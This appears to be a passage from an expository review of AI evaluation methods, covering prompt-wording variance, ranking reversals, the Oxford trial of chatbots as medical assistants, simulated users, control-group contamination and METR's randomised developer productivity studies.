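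In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), four versions of a prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the mean score. A fifth version did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Counting those answers as wrong would raise the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Whether they are wrong depends on the use, because a person could often have worked out which option the answer favored, but a program that needs a letter could not.

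Better scoring did not remove all the effects of wording. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, and this rose to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The average score stayed stable because the changes largely cancelled out, as they did between Singh's two compressed models. That is reassuring for benchmark scores, but it doesn't help a user who asks one question in one wording. The 12 templates were also tidy paraphrases, which *Brittlebench* found to be the mildest type of change for most models, so the study provides little evidence about typing errors.

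Some experiments find almost no effect of wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' choices on 262 pairs of original and paraphrased dilemmas about what to protect first, and detected no reliable shift. Researchers can't assume in advance that wording matters a great deal or hardly at all, so they have to design experiments that allow for both.

### Prompts as a random factor

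Researchers already treat test cases as a sample from a larger population, and they can do the same with prompts. They first define the population, for example the ways adults who used a health service last year phrased a request for advice. The definition needs a date because phrasing can change over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the later prompts were less explicit, more fragmentary and less polite.

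The researchers then draw prompts from that population at random and run every test item with every prompt, which statisticians call *crossing*. Messing adds that all the prompts must ask for the same task in the same answer format, because otherwise the variance between them includes differences between tasks. The US standards agency NIST also recommends explicit statistical models of this kind for benchmarks, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

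To treat prompt as a *random factor* is to regard the prompts in a test as a sample and to draw conclusions about the population they came from. The variance of the mean score is then

Var(mean) = σ²_P / P + σ²_I / I + σ²_PI / (P × I) + σ²_R / (P × I × R).

Here P is the number of prompts, I is the number of items, and R is the number of runs for each pair of prompt and item. σ²_P and σ²_I are the variances in average score between prompts and between items. σ²_PI is the interaction variance, which measures how much the effect of a prompt differs from item to item. σ²_R is the variance between repeated runs of the same prompt and item. Hua's team found a small σ²_P and a large σ²_PI. The interaction term is divided by P × I, so it has almost no effect on the average score of a large test.

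Suppose a model gets 80% of items right and the standard deviation between prompts is 5 points. With one prompt, the choice of prompt adds 5² = 25 to the variance of the score, so the standard error is at least 5 points however many items the tester uses. With 25 prompts, it adds 25 / 25 = 1, so the error from prompts falls to 1 point.

We assume the other variances, in squared percentage points, are 900 between items, 300 for the interaction between prompts and items, and 375 between runs. Adding the 25 for prompts gives 1,600, the variance of a right-or-wrong score with an 80% success rate. With one run per prompt-item pair, four designs compare as follows.

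| Design | Model calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000 items | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 5 prompts crossed with 200 items | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 25 prompts crossed with 1,000 items | 25,000 | 1.4 |
| 25 prompts shared out among 1,000 items, 40 items each | 1,000 | 1.6 |

A tester with one prompt and 1,000 items would see only the spread between items and calculate a standard error of about 1.3 points. Their 95% interval would contain the true average only about 37% of the time. Adding items makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the average for that one prompt. Messing found the same problem in real data, using a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. With one judge and one prompt, intervals meant to contain the target 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons.

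The design in the last row of the table offers the best trade-off between precision and number of calls. It pairs each item with one randomly chosen prompt, yet the result is almost as precise as full crossing, which takes 25 times as many calls. However, it can't show which items depend on the wording. A sensible compromise is to run a small crossed pilot to estimate the variances, then a main study that divides the prompts among the items.

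The pilot needs more than a handful of prompts. If prompt averages follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate based on five prompts. A pilot may also show that the error comes from something other than prompt wording. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between the grading models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Run-to-run variation can matter too, especially for refusals. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict over 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts.

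### How one prompt can reverse a ranking

When researchers compare two models, they usually give both the same prompt and assume that this makes the comparison fair. It does only if the prompt helps or harms both equally. Let σ²_P be the variance between prompts for each model and ρ the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. Even with unlimited items, the difference between the models then has a variance of

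2σ²_P (1 − ρ) / P.

This is the formula for paired cases, applied to prompts. Suppose that model A scores 2 points higher than model B on average over all prompts, and that each model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts. If ρ = 0, the difference on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and B scores higher on 39% of prompts. If ρ = 0.8, B scores higher on 26%. Averaging over 25 shared prompts with ρ = 0 reduces the chance that B scores higher to 8%.

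In practice ρ, the correlation between two models' performance across formats, may be low. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model was only weakly correlated with its performance on another. They also compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test over items can't detect such reversals because it holds the prompt fixed.

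*Brittlebench* found that a single type of prompt change altered the ranking of six current open models in 63% of cases. That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts even a swap between two nearly equal models. The correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative. Without solved examples in the prompt, it ranged from about 0.9 for split words down to 0.63–0.67 for added quotation marks and newlines. The effect was mild in *RealSWE*, where realistic requests moved MiMo V2.5 Pro from fourth place to second, past models that had led it by a point or less. A published ranking should therefore give the uncertainty in each difference between models, calculated over prompts as well as items.

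### Average, worst, best or deployed?

Sampling prompts gives a good estimate of the average score, but the average is not always the right quantity to estimate. It suits claims about reliability, such as how often a service gives correct advice, if the sample includes each kind of prompt in proportion to how often people use it. A list of typos and paraphrases written by researchers doesn't have those proportions, so its average doesn't describe any particular group of users. When researchers make a claim about reliability, they should also report the share of items that the model gets right under every prompt.

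A company that has fixed its system prompt wants to know how its product performs with that prompt, and averaging over prompts it will never use would make the result less relevant. The system prompt is then held constant as part of the treatment, so it contributes no variance. Users' messages still vary, so the researcher has to sample them. The result applies only until the company edits the system prompt.

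A model's score with its best prompt is a suitable measure for a developer who will search for a good prompt before launch. It can rank models differently from their average score across prompts. On one of Mizrahi's benchmarks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 with their best instructions but trailed them on average. The best prompt's score is also biased upwards, because the top prompt wins partly by luck. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the prompt that won most often on school maths problems came first in only about 40% of repeated evaluations with 50 examples. Developers should therefore choose the prompt on one set of items and measure it on another. A researcher who tunes a prompt until a desired result appears can also benefit from luck, although Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by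 Preregistering for the Next LLM*, found that such results usually disappear on the next model.

Claims about harm often need the worst case across prompts, because the average says little about a user who keeps rephrasing a request until a safeguard fails. In tests of whether a model *can* help with something dangerous, the worst case is its performance with the best prompt an attacker could find. For ordinary users who aren't attacking anything, the first thing to know is how many the model harms, which requires an average over their real prompts. A rare phrasing with a fatal result deserves a separate report.

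A model can do far worse with its worst prompt than it does on average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 45 points more with its best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes another team's tests of several open models on a benchmark called RobustAlpacaEval. Even the strong models did much worse with their worst prompts, which were often unpredictable.

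A measured worst case also depends on how hard the testers looked. If the average scores of different prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of ten will on average be 7.7 points below the mean, and the lowest of 100 will be 12.5 points below it. An attacker's prompts may not follow that curve. In *Brittlebench*, combining two changes cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. The worst result in a test is therefore only a lower bound on how badly the model can fail, and it means little unless the testers state how many prompts they tried and how they found them.

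## Does a model that does well alone also help its users?

In the experiments described so far, a researcher wrote the prompts and scored the answers. Members of the public have to decide for themselves what to tell a model and how to interpret its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the trial with 1,298 participants introduced earlier, measured how much this matters. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested three models on the same ten medical scenarios, both alone and with members of the public using them.

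### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, the team recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read up to two scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. The conditions ranged from the common cold to subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. They then named the healthcare service they needed and the medical conditions that had led them to choose it.

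The team stratified the randomisation by demographic traits so each of the four arms resembled the UK adult population. Participants in three arms used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and didn't know which model they had. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Data collection stopped at 600 responses per arm. Another 101 people quit partway through, in similar numbers from each arm, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

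Two separate groups of doctors set the correct answers. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. For every scenario, their combined list included the condition the writers had in mind, which is good evidence that the texts were clear. No outside doctors checked the courses of action, and because the three doctors edited each text until they agreed, their agreement doesn't show how often other doctors would choose the same course of action.

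### Worse than a search engine, or no better

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of responses and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was better than the model users at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the model users' responses named one, roughly 47% of the control group's did. The paper's abstract describes the model users as "no better than the control group" on both questions, which understates the result for conditions.

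The statistical tests treat the 600 responses in an arm as independent, although most participants gave two. This can't overturn the finding, because even if each person's two answers were perfectly correlated, the design effect would be 2 and the interval would widen only to about 1.3 to 2.3. None of the three model arms differed significantly from the control group on the course of action. The 95% interval for each of those differences extends almost 6 points either way, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

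The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the model. The scoring rule gave credit for any match, which favours long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model told to name all relevant conditions may well name more. The question about the course of action allowed only one answer, and accuracy on it fell by about 12 points.

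The models were also less accurate on that question. Llama 3 chose correctly only 48.8% of the time on its own, so a participant who gave it every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have been wrong about half the time. Earlier studies also suggest that using a model could improve people's accuracy only modestly. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found average accuracies in choosing a level of care of 47% to 62% for laypeople and 58% to 70% for language models.

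### What users told the models

The team searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found fewer than the models had named alone.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

To find out why, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Because the sample is small, the share of all conversations with incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity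 to suggest other causes. Some of the gap may also exist because participants asked what to do but not what was wrong.

The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice.

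CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reported that user error appeared to cause about half of the mistakes. Calling this "user error" is harsh, because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors find out by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. A chatbot that waits for patients to volunteer their history skips much of this questioning.

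Transcripts can suggest causes, but confirming them requires an experiment that changes something. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues built a chatbot that asks for missing details before it answers. In a randomised, blinded study, people with questions about their own health rated it more helpful and more relevant than an ordinary chatbot. But laypeople's ratings may be a poor measure of whether advice is correct. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots. The physicians' scores differed clearly between chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

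Another remedy is to train the users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned residents of 11 Chinese provinces to consult a chatbot with or without short video lessons on how to use it. Evaluators judged the participants' awareness of their health needs from the conversations. Among the 2,113 people analysed, those who had the lessons scored 2.95, against 2.34 for the others. The lessons therefore improved conversations with this chatbot, but the trial had no usual-care arm, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped people.

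### What they took from the answers

Many participants in the Oxford trial had a relevant condition on the screen and didn't name it. The models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' responses included one. Even if every correct response came from the model, only about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition reported it.

Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so picking at random from the model's suggestions would have done almost as well. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which suggests that some people relied on how confident the model sounded.

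*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* shows a similar failure in a separate randomised trial. Laypeople judged how urgently a case needed care, consulted either ChatGPT or a symptom-checker app called Ada, then judged it again. Their accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. Nearly all of Ada's benefit came from cases that people could safely treat at home, where accuracy rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT.

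Even Ada's users, when they had started out wrong and Ada was right, switched to the correct answer in only 63 of 170 cases. Ada's better results suggest that a chat window is a poor format for this task, but the two products also differ in how they reach medical conclusions, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the format.

People with medical training seem to get much more from the same kind of tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were correct, compared with none in the control group. The students probably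 knew which findings to give the model and could recognise a plausible answer. The diseases were also rarer than most in the Oxford trial, so a model could help more.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Human trials are slow and expensive, so the Oxford team checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted its results. The team added both tests after pre-registering the trial, so they are exploratory.

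In one test, the researchers gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. For each of 30 pairings of model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's exam score with the scores of the people who used it on that scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairings, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several pairings, a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%.

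The exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. That finding is weaker, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points, which is enough noise to hide a real relationship. The gap between exam scores and participants' results doesn't have this problem. A simple explanation for the gap is that an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, so it doesn't test either step where participants went wrong.

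In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It was given a scenario, told to act as someone without medical knowledge, and had one of the three models to consult. The team ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each pairing of scenario and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for human participants.

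The simulated patients also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 pairings, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated scores were unrelated to the human scores.

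The prompt used here was only a paragraph long, and a more careful simulation might do better. But two studies of non-medical tasks give little reason to expect that a stronger model will fix the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that more capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully, and that simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were politer and asked more questions than real people did. Tests with simulated users underestimated an AI agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

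Before the Chinese trial of video lessons, Li and colleagues tried the lessons on simulated patients, so the two results can be compared directly. The simulation predicted a gain of 1.25 points in health awareness, about twice the 0.61 points that real residents gained. It still got the direction right, so simulated users may be useful for finding faults in a chatbot before people use it.

### Would a newer model help?

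In response to the Oxford trial, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that the company had phased out the version tested and, citing internal data, that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. The first claim is clearly true, as all three models tested dated from 2024 and were well behind the best available by the time the paper appeared.

Better medical knowledge alone would not change the result for naming conditions, because the old models already named a relevant one 94.9% of the time. It could improve advice about the course of action, where they were right only 56.3% of the time. A newer model could also help by asking better questions or giving one clear recommendation instead of several. Only a trial with users can show whether current models do this well enough.

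*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five models averaged 63.6% with an exam-style prompt and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. That is encouraging about the models, but researchers wrote the messages, so the test had no real users who could leave out a symptom or misread the reply. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026).

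Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, raised a different objection with CNA: people may use a chatbot differently when the illness is their own. Real patients might do better or worse than the trial's participants. Someone in pain has a stronger reason to be thorough than a participant earning £2.25, and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But the scenarios described the symptoms in clear sentences, while real patients must find the words themselves, perhaps while frightened. The trial therefore doesn't show how often chatbots mislead sick people, but it does show that a model can score well alone without its users scoring well.

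### A chatbot in the waiting room

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with people who had come to hospital about their own health or a relative's. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral letter. The team's chatbot, PreA, interviews patients on their phones before the consultation, then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

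The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people at two hospitals in western China to three groups: PreA alone, PreA with an assistant to help them use it, or no PreA. They analysed 2,069 of these people, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. The researchers did not change the chatbot during the trial. The trial had three primary endpoints, and its main comparison was PreA alone against no PreA.

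| Primary endpoint | PreA alone (691 people) | No PreA (689 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctors' rating of the report's help in coordinating care, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Consultations with an assistant's help averaged 3.17 minutes, so patients seem to have managed the chatbot well enough on their own.

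The shorter consultation is the most convincing result because it comes from records instead of opinions. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading the PreA report than the control report, so they saved about 65 seconds per patient overall. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which added to their total effort, but they did this while they were waiting anyway. Doctors could tell which patients had used PreA, so some may have hurried those consultations.

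The doctors' ratings are less impressive than they look, because the report in the control arm contained only the patient's age and sex. Doctors would probably have rated a paper questionnaire about symptoms higher than that too. Participating doctors also saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial. But nobody randomised the doctors, so those who took part may have been faster or busier anyway.

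None of the primary endpoints measured whether patients got the right diagnosis. In a later comparison, PreA's suggested diagnosis agreed with the doctor's notes in 66.7% of cases. It disagreed in at most 5.7%, but most of the remaining notes were blank. The researchers also trained a program to tell the notes of PreA patients from those of the control group, and it did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot's conclusions, but it also means that the trial found no sign that PreA had improved the doctors' decisions.

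PreA avoided both of the Oxford participants' difficulties. It asked the questions, so patients didn't have to guess what mattered, and a specialist judged its suggestions. That may be why it helped, but comparing the trials can't prove it because they also differ in country, task and outcome. Their results don't contradict each other, since PreA saved doctors' time, while the Oxford trial tested whether people could decide for themselves what care they needed.

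### Written cases and real patients

A scenario trial has an answer key, so researchers can tell whether one group's decisions were more accurate than another's. They can also include as many emergencies as they like without putting anybody in danger. Each arm of the Oxford trial produced around 60 responses about a brain haemorrhage, far more than an ordinary clinic would see in a study of the same size. Applying the trial's results to patients requires an assumption about how people behave when they are ill.

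A field trial needs no such assumption, but the outcomes that matter most are rare and slow to appear. Suppose that 1% of patients suffer serious harm from a missed diagnosis and a chatbot halves that rate. A trial would need about 4,700 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, roughly seven times as many per arm as PreA had. Researchers would also have to follow the patients until the true diagnoses became clear. Consultation times and satisfaction scores are available the same day, which helps explain why trials use them.

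A study of a chatbot with real patients needs a comparison group to show whether the chatbot helps them. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study that had no such group. Supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, zero stops in 98 conversations is still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%.

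## What should the comparison group have, and how is it kept from using AI?

An experiment measures a model's effect as a difference from a comparison group, so the effect depends on what that group has. The Oxford researchers let their control group use its usual search engines and websites. If they had given the group nothing, or a doctor to phone, they would have measured a different effect from the same conversations with the same models.

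### One model, six effects

Suppose people who use a new model score 70 on average at a practical task. The table compares them with six other groups, using invented scores.

| The comparison group has | Its score | Effect of the new model | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 40 | +30 | How much better do people do than unaided? |
| Internet search without AI | 55 | +15 | Does the model add to what people can find online? |
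| Search with AI summaries | 60 | +10 | What does a chatbot add to the AI that people meet anyway? |
| Whatever they normally use | 62 | +8 | What would change if these people got the model today? |
| An older model | 66 | +4 | What does the new release add? |
| A human expert to consult | 75 | −5 | Can the model replace an expert's advice? |

All six effects are correct, but an employer deciding whether to buy the model for these people needs the +8, and the +30 would badly mislead them. The +8 also goes out of date fastest, because as more people start using chatbots by habit, the comparison group's score rises and the effect shrinks, even if the new model works just as well.

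People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers vary widely in what they allow the comparison group to use. Some permit only basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or other software. A language model rarely replaces just one earlier tool. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so even a study "without AI" compares one technology with another. The interviewees wanted researchers to state which tool or way of working the model replaces, and to agree on standard comparison conditions for common settings such as academic research.

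### What the practitioners reported

Paskov's team looked for people with experience of uplift studies by starting from the published literature and asking each contact to suggest others. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six studies were about biology, and seven examined worst-case misuse. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons, so a literature review would miss them. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. The interviews show which problems researchers run into, but not how common each one is.

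*Contamination* occurs when people in the comparison group use the tested tool or a similar one. *Spillover* occurs when the tool affects them indirectly, as with the shared office templates described earlier. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the comparison group probably can't get the drug. Anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Long studies in real workplaces and classrooms are the most vulnerable to both problems, because people have time to talk and many chances to cheat. Short laboratory studies are less vulnerable, but they resemble real use less.

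The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and monitoring the comparison group. Researchers can also schedule the two groups at different times or recruit people from scattered places. After the study, they can offer an amnesty, in which participants admit to using AI without penalty. This is a useful addition to technical controls because participants can still use their phones when a laptop is blocked. Several interviewees also wanted to pay participants in ways that reward following the rules. Paying for good results makes participants try as hard as they would at work, but also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

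### Randomising whole teams

If colleagues share what they learn, researchers can randomly assign whole teams to have the model or go without, which is called *cluster randomisation*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation so that people who influence one another are in the same arm.

Cluster randomisation reduces precision because members of a team resemble one another. For example, a trial might have 200 people in 20 teams of ten, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. If individuals are randomised, the standard error of the difference between the arms is 1.4 points. Randomising teams multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises the standard error to 1.9 points.

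Whether randomising teams is worth the larger chance error depends on how much people share. If shared advice raises the comparison group's scores by 2 points, the estimate from individual randomisation is off by 2 points on average. Its typical total error is √(1.4² + 2²) ≈ 2.4 points, which is larger than the error from randomising teams. Individual randomisation is more accurate if sharing raises the scores by less than about 1.3 points. A larger study shrinks the chance error but not the bias, so with four times as many teams this break-even point falls to about 0.7 points. Teams that work closely together need to be in the same cluster, or advice will still cross between the arms.

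### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

Suppose 90% of the treatment arm and 30% of the comparison arm use AI, and the treatment arm scores 10 points higher. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares people by the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used AI, so it gives an effect of 10 points. It has no selection bias because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. But it estimates the effect of assigning people to have the model in these conditions, which is smaller than the effect of using it.

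To estimate the effect of use, researchers divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use:

10 / (0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 16.7 points.

The table shows why this works, with invented scores for three kinds of people.

| Kind of person | Share | Score in the treatment arm | Score in the comparison arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in either arm | 30% | 90 | 90 |
| Uses AI only in the treatment arm | 60% | 76.7 | 60 |
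| Never uses AI | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone | 100% | 78 | 68 |

People who always or never use AI score the same in both arms, so the entire 10-point difference comes from the 60% who use AI only in the treatment arm. Statisticians call this group *compliers*. The compliers' average gain must be 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7 points. Researchers can calculate this gain, called the *complier effect*, without knowing which participants are compliers.

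Some interviewees proposed removing people in the comparison group who break the rules, but this reintroduces selection bias. In the example, the rest of the comparison group averages 58.6, so the effect appears to be 19.4 points. The comparison group has lost its habitual AI users, who are strong in this example, while the treatment group has kept them. If habitual users were weak and scored 50, removing them would make the effect appear to be 7.4 points. The complier effect would be 16.7 points in both cases. Logs and amnesties are therefore more useful for measuring how many people used AI than for deciding whom to remove.

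The estimate of 16.7 points requires more than random assignment and the absence of spillover. Assignment must affect scores only by changing whether people use AI. This assumption fails if people do worse because they are disappointed to be in the comparison group, or if habitual users in that group use AI less than they would have with permission. If open access would have gained the habitual users another 5 points, they would account for 1.5 of the 10 points, and the complier effect would be 8.5 / 0.6 ≈ 14.2 points. The estimate also assumes that nobody does the reverse of what the researchers assign, using AI only when told not to. Finally, researchers must measure use accurately. If 45% of the comparison group used AI but only 30% admitted it, the correct estimate would be 10 / 0.45 ≈ 22.2 points.

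Even when all these assumptions hold, the result applies only to compliers. It doesn't show how much the keenest users gain, because nobody observed them without AI. Contamination also increases the number of people a study needs. If AI use differs by 60 percentage points between the arms, the difference in average outcomes is only 60% of the complier effect, so detecting it takes 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many people.

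### A coin flip for every task

Researchers can also use each person as their own comparison. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with 16 programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers maintained large open-source projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for five years on average.

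Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but they could still use search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took.

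Skill differences between programmers largely cancel in this design, for the same reason that pairing helps in model-only experiments. Defining the tasks before the coin flip also prevents AI from inflating the outcome. In a study that counts finished tasks or lines of code, a programmer with AI could look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. The design's weakness is spillover, since a programmer who uses an AI tool to learn how part of a project works can use that knowledge on a later task without AI.

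The team measured the change in completion time,

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI forbidden] − 1.

Across 246 tasks of about two hours each, S was +19%, meaning that allowing AI made the work slower. The confidence interval, +2% to +39%, only just excluded zero. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts. The 19% comes from a regression that corrects for this. The correction is safe because the programmers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so AI could not have influenced them.

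Compliance was good. The researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings, and in the recordings they labelled, programmers used AI on 83.6% of the tasks that allowed it. If those figures hold for every task, AI use differed by about 78 percentage points between tasks that allowed it and tasks that didn't, and the slowdown on tasks where permission changed what programmers did was roughly 19 / 0.78 ≈ 24%. For a company deciding whether to allow AI tools, the 19% is the relevant figure, since its programmers could also choose when to use them.

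The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Without the tasks done without AI, the researchers would have had only those beliefs, which were about 40 points off. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, including the programmers' deep familiarity with their code and the AI's unreliability. The programmers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to newer tools or unfamiliar projects.

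### The programmers who would not go without

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. By February 2026, it no longer trusted the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

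METR (2026) reported these estimates, in which a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 people | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The confidence intervals for both estimates from the second trial include zero. The shift among the returning programmers suggests that newer tools helped them, but six of the original 16 did not return, and those six may have been the ones who relied on AI most.

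Some participants also held back tasks, and in surveys 30% to 50% said they had done so because they didn't want to do those tasks without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Randomisation can't correct this, because only submitted tasks are randomised. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on work that makes up 70% of a programmer's normal hours, and 60% on the rest. The overall saving is 25%, but if the programmer submits only the first kind of work, even a flawless trial will measure a saving of 10%.

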